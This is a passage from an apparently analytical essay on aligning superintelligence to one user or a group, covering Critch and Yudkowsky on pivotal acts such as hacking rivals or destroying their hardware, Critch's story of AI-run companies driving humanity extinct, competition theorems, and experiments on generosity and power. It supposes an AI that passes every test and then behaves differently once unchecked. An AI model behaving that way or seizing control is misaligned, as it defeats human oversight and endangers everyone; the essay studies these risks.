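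How strongly this supports her priorities depends on how bad rule by a minority would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future shared by everyone is worth 1, and minority rule is worth *b*. If a year of work on atomic alignment turns a 10% chance of extinction into a 10% chance of minority rule, it gains 0.1*b*. If a year of work on social alignment turns a 10% chance of minority rule into a 10% chance of a shared future, it gains 0.1(1 − *b*). The work on atomic alignment is better if *b* is more than a half. If the minority is so cruel that its rule is worse than extinction, *b* is negative and the work on atomic alignment does harm.

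However, aligning an AI to a group may require first aligning one to a person. In that case, atomic alignment has to come first whatever *b* is. People who have solved it could still wait before deploying anything, but that would be hard if they expected a rival to finish within months.

### Critch's objections to planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger but thinks AI laboratories should not plan to remove it by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers a laboratory that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project. It might hack into competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run media campaigns against them or threaten them until they stop. Critch argues that having such a plan does damage long before anyone carries it out.

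Much of the damage comes from the laboratory having to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions won't want to work with them. As the staff grows, they will also distrust one another, because any new colleague with ordinary opinions might oppose the plan. A chief executive would have to worry that an employee might steal a copy of the AI and use it for what they believe is the greater good. If the team does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can respond, and might act rashly.

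The plan also frightens rivals. Other companies will learn from departing staff that the laboratory is willing to invade their property. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong. Critch expects this fear to make them race harder and take more risks.

Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act has a gap. He grants that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will. But he doesn't think it follows that the first group to succeed must destroy the others' hardware. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch even supports building tools that destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that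 emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan them.

His alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each contribute part of the change. In his example, they make the internet far more secure and build a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this network on the world, he would call that a pivotal act.

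Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan seemed milder only because it was vague. He is right that a network able to shut down any computer on Earth would be enormously powerful, however many people helped to build it. But it still matters who controls it, because twenty governments that must agree before using it can restrain one another, whereas nobody can restrain Dana's AI.

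Another commenter objected to Critch's claim that the argument has a gap. The commenter wrote that people who favour pivotal acts have usually noticed that governments could act instead, but are much more pessimistic about persuading them. The real disagreement seems to be over whether governments can be persuaded. Many supporters of pivotal acts would concede that one will probably fail, but they support it because they think regulation is more likely to fail.

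Critch's objections apply slightly differently to a laboratory using PSI. The laboratory wouldn't have to plan an attack, so it could hire people who would refuse to take part in one. But it couldn't promise that there would be no attack, because the AI would do whatever best served Dana's values. Rivals would have to consider everything a superintelligence might do on her behalf, which could frighten them more than a plan to burn their chips.

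### Protection without an attack

Critch and Yudkowsky both assume that humanity can't survive if other AGI projects continue. A commenter on Critch's post questioned this. A safe AI could defend people directly, for example by supplying vaccines against a new virus. It could deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, which would break far fewer norms than shutting AIs down in advance. It could also help rivals reach compromises, and its commercial success might let it extend its lead peacefully.

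The same commenter admitted that attackers usually have the advantage, and that a careful project might lose its lead because safety takes time and money. The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal. If blocking an attack takes ten times the resources of making one, the safe AI needs ten times the resources of everyone who might attack. Bioweapons could make this ratio much worse, since a defender has to protect billions of people from an attacker who has to infect only a few.

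A superintelligence with a big enough lead might therefore never need to attack anyone. This would be a good answer to the charge that Dana's AI has to begin with a crime, but a weaker answer to the complaint that she has too much power. To deter every dangerous project, her AI would have to know what everybody was building and be able to stop them, and the farmer would depend on it as much as he would after a pivotal act.

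### An AI for everyone

The rival strategy is to give everyone a superintelligence, including the farmer. Each AI would serve one user, so designers would still need to solve only the single-user problem and wouldn't have to write a rule for combining people's values. Nobody would have to rely on Dana's kindness, because anyone she tried to exploit would have an equally capable AI to defend them.

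However, *Alignment is not all you need* points out that universal access to advanced AI depends on the first group to build it being generous enough to share. If that group is large and well ahead, the strategy initially depends on a few people's goodwill, just as a one-user AI does. If several groups are close together, none has to be as generous, but each is under more pressure to hurry.

Access could also be very unequal. Kosoy considered a case in which AI was cheap and plentiful, so that personal AIs together had as much power as those of companies and governments. She expected companies and governments to use their capital to buy more and more AI until the rest of the population became irrelevant. In her view, only regulation that enforced wide access could prevent this. She compared such regulation to the state's monopoly on violence, which societies accept because they couldn't uphold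 the law without it.

Equal access would also give powerful AIs to people who want to hurt others. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger from superintelligence is the power it gives, and that it makes dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not any AI escapes control. If one person in a million would use a superintelligence to kill as many people as possible, giving a loyal AI to each of eight billion people would give one to 8,000 such killers. The other AIs could protect everyone only if defence were not much harder than attack. If it were, somebody would have to watch all the users and restrain some of them, which would again raise the problem of who controls the strongest AI.

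### Whether loyal AIs would cooperate

Even if no user is malicious, their AIs might harm everyone through competition. In one of the stories Critch published in 2021 to illustrate this, companies adopt AI management software, and the more automated companies make faster and better deals and begin to trade mainly with one another. The mines, builders and utilities among them, together with new factories that can build almost anything, form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers. Even the companies' boards increasingly struggle to tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the web uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

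Kosoy replied that the AIs in the stories were misaligned with their users. Christiano made the same point in detail. A loyal AI running a company would also automate, trade and grow quickly, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, which would include oxygen if they were running out of it. If competition was driving every company towards disaster, a loyal AI would explain this to its board and look for an agreement with the other companies.

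Critch answered that he had meant the stories to describe a failure to bargain. In them, the boards have told their AIs to decide faster than any person can follow, because every other board has done so. Each AI is doing roughly what its board wants, given what the others are doing, though all the boards would prefer everyone to slow down. Critch also rejected the idea that an AI is either aligned or not. An AI can be nearly aligned, as 0.9999 is nearly 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison works only if the AIs' small errors compound. They may not if a company corrects them as it goes along, or if they point in different directions and largely cancel out.

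They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose one company reinvests everything it earns and grows ten-billion-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, a second company that spends 1% of its earnings on people grows about eight-billion-fold in the same time, so it ends up with about 80% as much and can stay in business. A third company that spends 20% ends up with only a hundredth as much. Christiano thinks the necessary share is tiny in the long run. Critch agrees but worries that in the early years the share could be much larger and ruthless companies might quickly push out the others.

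Kosoy thinks single-user alignment may be enough to solve the problem, because people could ask their loyal AIs to design ones that cooperate better. The AIs would also have an incentive to rewrite themselves to cooperate, even if each thought the others were unlikely to do the same. Suppose two AIs each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Now suppose one AI rewrites itself to cooperate only with AIs that it can see have made the same change. It gets 3 if the other has also changed and still gets 1 if not, so it can gain from the change and can't lose.

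This works only if each AI can check how the other will behave. Many deals may also be possible, each better for a different side, and AIs that hold out for their favourites could end up with none. Kosoy presented her argument as plausible rather than settled and called for more research.

In a later debate that reached a similar point, one participant imagined two teams of people and AIs. The people in the first tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in the second ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, that will be the first team, whose people will no longer be in charge. An opponent asked why both teams couldn't survive, and thought that people who wanted power for themselves were unlikely to give it away by accident. The example seems to depend on competition so fierce that a small disadvantage is fatal. Countries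 and companies often survive for a long time alongside much larger ones.

### What competition can guarantee

Some recent theorems show that competition can help users even when none of the AIs is loyal to them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a doctor who consults AIs from several drug companies. The AIs have information about the patient's illness that the doctor lacks. Each company wants the patient to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drug.

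The main assumption is that some weighted combination of the companies' utility functions is close to the doctor's. Let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be what company *i* gets if she takes action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and let *u*(*a*, *y*) be what she gets. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to at most 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every *a* and *y*

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

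where ε is a small error. Suppose there are three companies, and each values the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its drug. Whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one company gets the bonus. The average of the three utility functions is therefore the patient's benefit plus 0.1, and subtracting 0.1 gives the doctor's utility function exactly. This wouldn't work if one of the drugs came from a company with no AI in the market.

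The result is easiest to see if the doctor tests all the AIs and then signs up with the one that serves her best. Suppose she gets less than a perfectly aligned AI would give her. Her utility is an average of the companies' utilities, so a perfectly aligned AI would raise that average, and at least one company would gain. That company can align its own AI perfectly to her, and she will choose it. The original situation therefore wasn't a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no company can gain by changing only its own AI. With an error of ε, the same reasoning shows that in equilibrium she gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

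Collina and colleagues prove two results about a doctor who talks to all the AIs before each decision. If a perfectly aligned AI could teach her which action is best, she learns this in every equilibrium. If a perfectly aligned AI could teach her roughly how good every action is, she does nearly as well as possible by reporting her beliefs plainly and usually, but not always, picking the action that looks best to her.

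In a test of the main assumption, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a person's values. It then judged them under 100 reworded versions of the prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best combination of these versions was much closer to the original than any single version. Combinations of language models' answers also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any one model's did. But rewording a prompt mostly produces scattered errors, which cancel out easily. AI companies might share a bias, such as wanting users to spend more time with their products, and no weighted average would remove it.

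*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. It assumes that each company's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's utility is close to a combination of the different companies' parts for that user. If companies can offer each user a different AI, then in every equilibrium every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned AI that has only the information all the companies share. This remains true if a new user arrives with quite different preferences.

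If every user has to get the same AI, the guarantee can fail. A company might withhold information that would help Dana because it dislikes what the farmer would do with it, and Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the AIs tell users essentially nothing useful. Preventing this requires stronger assumptions, including that some of the companies' goals are combinations of what their users want. In tests on polling data, with demographic groups as the users, the errors for this stronger condition were about 40% larger.

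These theorems support giving each person a separate AI, but their model leaves out most of what worries Critch. In the model, the AIs only talk and people take all the actions, so no AI can build a weapon, buy up farmland or stop the others from competing. Each user's utility also depends only on the user's own action and the state of the world, so nothing Dana does can hurt the farmer. In the production web, people die because of what other people's companies do. The theorems also require that companies commit to how their AIs will behave before users choose, and that users can find out which AI serves them best. A superintelligence might pass every test and then behave differently once it no longer needed customers.

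### Agreeing to wait

Both strategies would be safer with more time. Laboratories could gain that time by agreeing on limits to how capable their AIs may become, with each company allowed to pass a limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards.

Such an agreement would resemble Critch's pivotal process much more than a pivotal act. Several companies would hold back together, and none would need to attack the others or get far ahead first. But the limits would bind only those who signed, unless governments enforced them. A company could also cheat by exploiting a poor measure of capability.

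Kosoy also wants to stop other work on AI capabilities, but not forever. She thinks that protecting the world from unaligned AI without the help of a very advanced AI is probably much harder than solving the technical problem of alignment, and that even if it worked, people would give up enormous benefits. Agreed limits would be compatible with her view, since companies could pass each limit once they had the safeguards. The limits would give theorists more time to finish a protocol such as PSI, or to extend it to groups. An AI loyal to one person could still satisfy the limits, because they cover how capable an AI is and how well its makers can control it, but not whom it serves.

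## Would one person's values protect everyone else?

If Dana's AI meets every agreed limit and works exactly as Kosoy intends, the farmer's safety depends on Dana's values. Defenders expect those values to protect him, because ordinary people care about others. In 2021 Wei Dai and Kosoy argued over how far ordinary people's values can be relied on to protect others, and experiments on generosity and power test parts of each position.

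### Where moral behaviour comes from

Dai worries that many alignment researchers think everyone approaches morality as a philosopher does, suspecting that they are confused about right and wrong and wanting to reason their way to something better. He thinks this describes few people besides moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. To explain how everyone else approaches morality, he uses Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which treats it as a way of earning status in a group. Someone who gains respect by holding firmly to the group's rules has little reason to question them.

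A loyal AI could make such beliefs permanent. Dai asks what happens if people tell the AI to make them more moral, and to them that partly means having fewer doubts about what they already believe. Part of him fears many futures with "solved" alignment more than a future where a paperclip-making AI wipes out life, because they could contain suffering on an enormous scale.

Kosoy replied that nearly everyone's morality comes from something like a status game. She says this includes moral philosophers, whose tribe awards status for different things, and Dai agreed. She distinguishes this morality from a person's true intrinsic values, which she defines as the values relative to which the person seems most like a rational agent. She thinks these values are largely genetic and that much professed morality is pretence, so a fierce moralist and a patient philosopher might want much the same things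 but pursue them differently.

If she is right, much depends on people's underlying concern for others, which Kosoy describes as real but "very unequally distributed". Her claim that values are fixed is a conjecture. When Dai asked why she believed it, she pointed loosely to Robin Hanson's signalling theories, which hold that much behaviour serves to impress other people, and said she hadn't felt motivated enough to write the idea up. Dai's account also has gaps. One critic complained that people who explain things by "status" rarely define it, so it can explain anything. Another wanted a concrete scenario, or a simple model, in which moral debate goes wrong *because* the AI is aligned.

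*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues, more hopefully, that people should largely agree on questions such as whether to enslave others, because human brains are very similar. They will disagree more about which ice cream is best, but there each person can have what they like.

The example of slavery poses a problem for Kosoy's argument, though. Human genes have barely changed since 1800, when slavery was legal in much of the world. If values are mostly genetic, the slaveholders' values were much like Dana's, and abolition came from better information, different incentives or a change in what people pretended to value. Dana's AI would keep the better information, but it would have no reason of its own to preserve those incentives or what people pretend to value.

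### Decency that depends on an audience

Anyone who accepts Kosoy's psychology and also relies on Dana's kindness faces this difficulty. If much decent behaviour is a strategy for getting on with other people, an AI that infers the aim behind the strategy can pursue that aim by other means. Dana may keep her word because people who break theirs lose friends and customers, but a superintelligence doesn't need customers, so it may not have the same reason to keep its word.

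Suppose Dana finds ten lost wallets, eight in front of witnesses and two when she is alone, and returns all ten. Compare two goals that might explain this, "the owners get their money back" and "people think well of me", and assume they are equally simple. Under Kosoy's inference rule, with a baseline that treats returning and keeping as equally likely, a goal's weight doubles for each choice it explains. The first goal explains all ten choices and the second explains only the eight public ones, so the first gets four times the weight. The difference comes entirely from the two wallets Dana found alone. If she had kept both of those, the reputation goal would have had more weight.

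The AI has much more evidence than ten wallets, because Dana's policy covers situations that never arise, including many where nobody could find out what she did. It should therefore be good at telling a kind person from a prudent one. This puts the farmer at risk if many people who seem kind are only prudent.

A feeling can be useful and still be sincere. Perhaps guilt evolved because people who felt it made more reliable partners. If Dana feels guilty when she is alone, and acts on it, the guilt reflects something she values, and the AI should count it. Cruelty can also depend on an audience, including the atrocities that people commit in the name of morality. If people join in persecutions mainly to impress their neighbours, an AI that ignores what people do for show would disregard their support for persecution as well as their politeness. It would still count Dana's concern for strangers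 when nobody is looking, which experimenters have tried to measure.

### Giving to strangers

In a *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets her decide how much to give to someone else, usually a stranger, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of about 130 papers, covering more than 41,000 games. On average, people gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally and 5% gave it all away.

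A player who gives nothing may still care about the stranger. She preferred to keep one more dollar, but she might feel differently about her ten-billionth. Still, the amounts people give vary widely and depend a lot on the circumstances. In Engel's estimates, people who had earned the money gave about 17 percentage points less than people who had been given it. A user who had spent twenty years building a superintelligence might well feel that she had earned its benefits, and so share less of them.

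Concern is also stronger for people we know something about. When Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy told dictators the recipient's family name, average giving rose from 18% to 27%. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify the recipients and learn something about them, the average reached 52%. These results fit Kosoy's phrase about unequal distribution, but they are less reassuring for the eight billion people whose names Dana will never learn. People give more in total when there are several recipients, by about 15 points in Engel's estimates, but each one still gets less than a single recipient would.

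Some of this giving may be for show. In some early experiments, giving fell by about half when researchers made the choices secret even from themselves, but Engel found little effect of such secrecy in his pooled data. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis and found one important exception: giving drops markedly when the dictator may also take money from the stranger. Part of the drop could come from players who would otherwise have given nothing and now take money instead. But if some players who would have given something now give nothing, a fixed weight on the stranger's welfare can't explain the change, because the option they preferred before is still there. They may have given to avoid making the meanest choice available, and giving nothing is no longer the meanest choice when they can also take.

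### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether people want a fair result or only want to avoid seeming unfair. A player chooses between two options, and a coin toss before the game determines how each option affects a stranger.

| Option | The player gets | The stranger gets, if interests conflict | The stranger gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
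| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When players knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74% chose B and gave up a dollar. A second group saw only their own payoffs but could click a button to see the stranger's for free. About half didn't click. Of all the players in this second group whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 37% chose B.

This is strange behaviour for someone who cares about what the stranger gets. Suppose a player values her own dollars at 1 each and the stranger's at *w*. With everything visible, she chooses B if 5 + 5*w* is more than 6 + *w*, which is true when *w* is above a quarter. If she can click, staying ignorant and taking A is worth 6 + 3*w* on average, since the stranger is equally likely to get $1 or $5. Clicking and then choosing the fair option is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average, which is also better whenever *w* is above a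 quarter. So anyone who cares enough to choose B when everything is visible should also click. The players who are fair only when they can't avoid knowing must value something else, and Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people mainly dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves.

An AI could easily satisfy a user like this by taking the six dollars for her and never mentioning the stranger. Kosoy's protocol doesn't require the AI to ask before it acts, so the user would seldom face the kind of choice that makes her behave well.

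The effect has held up. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that people might not bother to click, so they replaced the button with two folders that took equal effort to open. They also paid the players in a way that hid each person's choice from the experimenters. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, though the exact percentages mean little because there were only 54 students, half of them dictators. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, later combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found an average fall of about 16 percentage points, much smaller than in the first experiments but still substantial.

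Selfishness may not be the only reason people avoid the facts. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports on 878 people who made several such choices over ten days, with a charity in place of the stranger. About 61% were generous whether or not they could avoid the facts, 19% were selfish in both cases, and 17% were generous only when they couldn't avoid the facts. The few others were generous only when they could. People were also nearly as likely to stay ignorant when dividing money between two charities, with nothing to gain, as when their own money was at stake. Tho Pesch and colleagues think some people stay ignorant because they dislike hard choices and others because they don't pay attention. Only about a fifth of those who stayed ignorant about the charity fitted the full pattern of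 avoiding the facts in order to be selfish.

What a loyal AI would do depends heavily on these motives. If a user overlooks harm but would care if she noticed it, the AI can notice it for her, and strangers will be better off than if she had acted without it. If she looks away on purpose, the AI may serve her by helping her do so. On these figures, most people belong to neither group and would be generous anyway, but 61% is probably a little high because the participants who dropped out were less generous than those who stayed.

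### Leaders with more power

A dictator in these games has power over one person, and only for a moment. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied how much power people had. They randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders and gave each one either one follower or three. A leader could keep the default payments, share more equally, or take extra for herself. Some leaders had a fourth option, taking three times as much extra. Whenever a leader took 5 points, her followers together lost 6, so taking extra made the group poorer.

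| Estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% picked the selfish option, and the researchers told the whole group this result. They then made 168 people leaders for fifteen rounds of decisions. After the first five rounds, 72 of these leaders got two more followers, and after another five they also got the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with little power never made a selfish choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power.

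People were given power at random, so the difference can't be due to selfish people seeking it. Leaders who had scored high on honesty in a questionnaire some weeks earlier behaved better at the start, but power increased their selfishness about as much as anyone else's, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a safe user with a personality test. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

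### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Bendahan and colleagues call this corruption. In their model, a leader who takes an amount *x* has the utility

*L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the money she starts with, *l* is what she gains for each unit she takes, and *n* is the most that other people consider acceptable. The number *c*(*p*) is how bad she feels about each unit beyond that, and it gets smaller as her power *p* grows. A leader who once stopped at the norm may therefore go past it when she gets more power, because breaking the norm bothers her less.

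The results also fit a simpler explanation in which leaders' values don't change. Suppose a leader feels 100 points' worth of guilt for breaking the norm, however much she takes. She will refuse a gain of 50 points and accept a gain of 150, though her values are the same in both cases. In the second experiment, the larger increase in selfishness came with the larger prize. The estimated chance that a powerful leader was selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when she got more followers, and then to 39% when she got the more lucrative option.

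Even the smaller rise is hard to interpret. A selfish choice left a single follower with 10 points out of 70, but it left three followers with 50 each, because they shared the same total loss. Some leaders with more followers may have minded making that choice less because it hurt each person less.

### From a few dollars to the world

The leaders in the longer experiment earned $59 on average, and the worst choice cost a follower $1.20 a round. How they behaved with such small sums is not good evidence that they would try to take over the world. People may think little of taking a small sum from a stranger and still be horrified by the thought of ruining billions of lives.

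Being kind would also cost Dana less than it costs players in the games, because she could share enormous new wealth instead of giving up a few dollars of her own. To that extent, the experiments probably underestimate how generous she would be.

In other ways, dictator games may make the user look better than she would be. The players have no history with the strangers they are paired with. They don't hate them, fear them or think them wicked, and no player believes that taking a stranger's money is a moral duty. Dai worries about people who do harm because they are sure it is right, and dictator games barely measure that. The players also still live among police, employers and friends, and they have spent their lives behaving as though someone might find out. Nobody knows how much of that habit would survive in a person who could never again face consequences.

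The experiments make it hard to assume that any ordinary user would be safe for everyone else. Concern for strangers is common, but it varies a lot between people and often weakens when the stranger is anonymous or the temptation grows. Whether it would be enough to protect the farmer depends on who becomes the user and how quickly she runs out of things she wants more than the farmer's welfare.

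### What freezing the values does

Freezing Dana's values at launch is a good answer if power would have made a decent woman callous, but it solves nothing if power would only have revealed what was already there. The AI considers Dana's whole policy, including what she would do with power she has never had. If she would refuse 50 points but take 150, that was true of her before launch, and the AI can obtain prizes far larger than 150 points. Even real corruption might affect the goal the AI infers, because the program that describes Dana at launch also determines how she would behave after ten years in power. Kosoy's inference rule infers one simple goal from the entire policy and has no step that discards the responses of a corrupted Dana. How much those responses would affect the goal depends on which situations the baseline emphasises.

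Freezing Dana's values also keeps them from improving, though the AI can still apply them to new facts. If she always cared about animals that feel pain, and frogs turn out to feel it, the AI will protect frogs even before she finds out. But if she always knew that frogs feel pain and only later comes to care, the outcome depends on what she wanted at launch.

| What Dana wanted at launch | What the AI does about the frogs |
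|---|---|
| Healthy people and plenty of herons | Treats frogs as heron food |
| Whatever she would approve of after long and honest thought | Predicts that she would come to care, and protects them |
| To feel certain that she is right | Keeps arguments about frogs away from her |

Most people probably want some of each. Dai belongs firmly in the second row. He doesn't know what his values are or should be, and he wants the world arranged so that it won't be a huge disappointment whatever he eventually concludes. Kosoy is moderately sure of her own values, and more sure that they aren't extremely different from most people's. She also argues that if people's values come from a long process of reflection, and an AI might disrupt that process, then this is already a problem of aligning an AI with a single user. That is a fair reply to someone who blames the trouble on disagreement between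 people, but her protocol would still have to solve the problem.

One fix is to count Dana's later values if she reached them by learning and ignore them if power or manipulation produced them. This requires a way to tell a good argument from one that is merely effective. Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against persuasion by AI may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress, and that this could take several decades at least. Kosoy's cut-off avoids the question by trusting no later change unless the earlier Dana would have trusted it.

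### Evidence that would move each side

An experiment could help show whether power reveals people's values or changes them. Researchers would first use many private choices, with prizes of very different sizes, to estimate how much each participant cares about strangers. They would then give power to some of the participants at random. If the estimates predicted how the powerful participants behaved, power would mostly be revealing people's values, and defenders would need to focus on choosing the user. If the estimates worked only for the participants without power, power would be changing people's values, and the case for freezing the user's values early would be much stronger.

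Kosoy's view that values are largely genetic predicts that people from very different moral cultures will treat outsiders similarly when they choose in secret and know the facts. If they do, and they stay reasonably kind as the sums at stake grow from a day's wages to a year's, Dai would have less reason to fear what a typical user wants. If people's private choices instead follow their group's morality, then they have absorbed that morality. A user from a cruel culture could then have cruel values, with no kinder ones underneath for the AI to act on.

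Defenders of aligning an AI to a single user would learn the most by running Kosoy's inference rule on a few thousand volunteers and counting how many give a positive weight to the people they like least. Until someone finds a practical algorithm for the rule, researchers could get partial evidence by repeating the dictator game with a recipient whom the player has good reason to hate.

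## Would a group target protect people inside and outside the group?

The farmer would no longer depend on Dana's kindness if he became a user himself. But the first AI to serve a group might serve ten people in a laboratory. Their bargain would settle how the ten shared the future, and the farmer would again count only as much as they cared about him.

### People outside the group

Ten people can agree to be more generous to outsiders than any of them would be alone, just as a group can agree to fund a shared good that no member would pay for by herself. Suppose each person values a unit of resources for outsiders a fifth as much as a unit for herself, however much anyone already has. A sole user with these values would keep everything, but a bargain among ten such users would give everything to the outsiders, because each unit given away is worth a fifth of a unit to each of the ten, or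 two units in total.

Members' dislike of outsiders adds up in the same way. Suppose harming outsiders in some way takes one unit of resources, and each member would enjoy the harm as much as having another fifth of a unit for herself. No member would use a whole unit on it alone. But if ten members split it, each gives up only a tenth of a unit, so all ten gain. How the farmer fares therefore depends on what the members have in common, and people who choose to work together may well share their dislikes.

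Kosoy would count everyone alive at launch as a user, including the farmer. She stops there because the AI can reliably identify only people who exist, and because the designers need only existing people's support to launch it. The second reason could also justify excluding the farmer, because a well-guarded laboratory may not need his support.

Anyone born after launch would be outside the group, and repeated rounds of bargaining might not help them. In the earlier example, 10% of users refused to share power. If they took a tenth of what was still open to newcomers in each generation, less than 10% would remain open after 22 generations. Kosoy's bargain has only one round, which the commenter who raised the problem came to accept. If there is a way of admitting future people that suits everyone, the first bargain should include it. But if the 10% would reject any way of admitting them,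 designers who required one would lose the support of that 10%.

This settles the matter only for people alive at launch. The other 90% can share what they have with their descendants, but the descendants have no claim of their own. People whom the AI creates inside someone's private utopia, perhaps for the owner to dominate, are in an even weaker position. They wouldn't exist at launch, so only the original users' sympathy could protect them.

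### Members who lie

Bargaining rules require information about what everybody wants, and members can gain by lying about it. In the marsh example, treating the mosquitoes beat draining the marsh by 60 to 40 under Nash's rule. If the farmer says that treatment is worth 3 to him instead of 6, its score falls to 30 and the AI drains the marsh, as he wanted. Dana can respond by understating what draining is worth to her, and the two can keep adjusting their false reports in this way.

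Kosoy proposed giving each user an "AI lawyer" that makes the best possible case for them. Users would then have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and nobody would gain an advantage by being a better liar. But the lawyers would still lie to the AI, so the outcome wouldn't be the one the bargaining rule picks for people's real values.

Dai pointed out a more serious problem. A lawyer can remove an outcome from the bargain by claiming that it is worse than death for his client. If enough lawyers do this, no acceptable outcome is left and everyone dies. Suppose Dana and the farmer each have a favourite outcome, worth 10 to its supporter and 6 to the other, while death is worth 0 to both. If both lawyers are honest, the AI tosses a coin. (The numbers are invented.)

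| What a client gets | The other lawyer is honest | The other lawyer exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Her lawyer is honest | 8 | 6 |
| Her lawyer exaggerates | 10 | 0 |

If the two lawyers are identical and can't coordinate, each will exaggerate a quarter of the time, because at that rate honesty and exaggeration work equally well on average. One time in sixteen, both exaggerate and everyone dies. Dai concluded that the chance of death can't be zero. That is slightly too strong, since one lawyer could always be honest, but identical lawyers can't decide which one it should be. He compared the problem to an AI race, in which people also endanger everyone for their own benefit.

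A milder fallback makes failure more likely. If the lawyers know that the designers would never let everyone die, and that failure is really worth 4 to each client, they each exaggerate half the time and the bargain fails a quarter of the time.

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and suggested some others:

- A weaker AI could make digital copies of people's minds for the main AI to inspect.
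- It could build perfect lie detectors, though these might miss people who deceive themselves.
- The main AI could learn from what people did before it gave them a reason to lie, if those records contain enough information.
- It could start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.
- Somebody might invent rules that make honesty pay. Most known rules of this kind use money, which doesn't seem to apply here, and there are many impossibility theorems for cases without it.

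Learning from the past fits best with her one-user protocol, which already ignores everything the user does after the AI starts to influence them. People who expected the bargain could start putting on an act years in advance. In principle, her inference rule should discount the act, because it also considers what they would do in situations where pretending gained them nothing. But nobody can run that rule yet, and the room that identifies the user was designed for one person.

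Another commenter thought that money already solves the whole problem of combining people's wishes, with the advantage that nobody can get more say by pretending to be several people. This advantage would matter if people could copy themselves before launch. Weighting wishes by money would also give a billionaire about as much say as a large town.

### Members who would rather everyone died

If the fallback is everyone's death, a single member who sincerely prefers a world without people can block every other outcome. A few antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, might still have this preference after long reflection.

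Kosoy expected to filter out such people. One commenter thought some filtering would almost certainly be necessary but couldn't see a principled rule for it. Suppose one member can't accept any world where people eat meat, and another can't accept any world where they don't. Removing either of them makes a deal possible, so the need for a deal doesn't determine whom to remove. The commenter didn't expect an intelligence test to help either. Clever people can reason their way to moral views that nobody would pick up from the surrounding culture, so the strangest views may be most common among them. Including everybody was meant to keep the makers from deciding whose values count, but a filter lets whoever writes it decide that.

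Kosoy's denosing step makes most filtering unnecessary. In the first round of bargaining, the antinatalist's score no longer depends on what other people experience, so he can block an outcome only if his own life in it would be worse than death. The second round starts from the result of the first, so he can't threaten extinction there either.

If he objects to people existing at all, whatever they experience, handling him requires Kosoy's stronger version, which also ignores his views on matters that nobody can observe. She can't apply it to everyone, because then nobody's views on those matters would count. The commenter asked whom it should apply to, and worried that a rule aimed at people willing to let the bargain fail would also catch altruists who fear a future full of suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to people who would really choose extinction to prevent suffering. She thought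 there were few of them, but somebody would still have to identify them.

### Fanatics and heretics

Kosoy mentions another possible fallback, in which the AI chooses a user at random and does what that user wants. This would remove the antinatalist's veto, since without a deal he would have only one chance in eight billion of getting his way.

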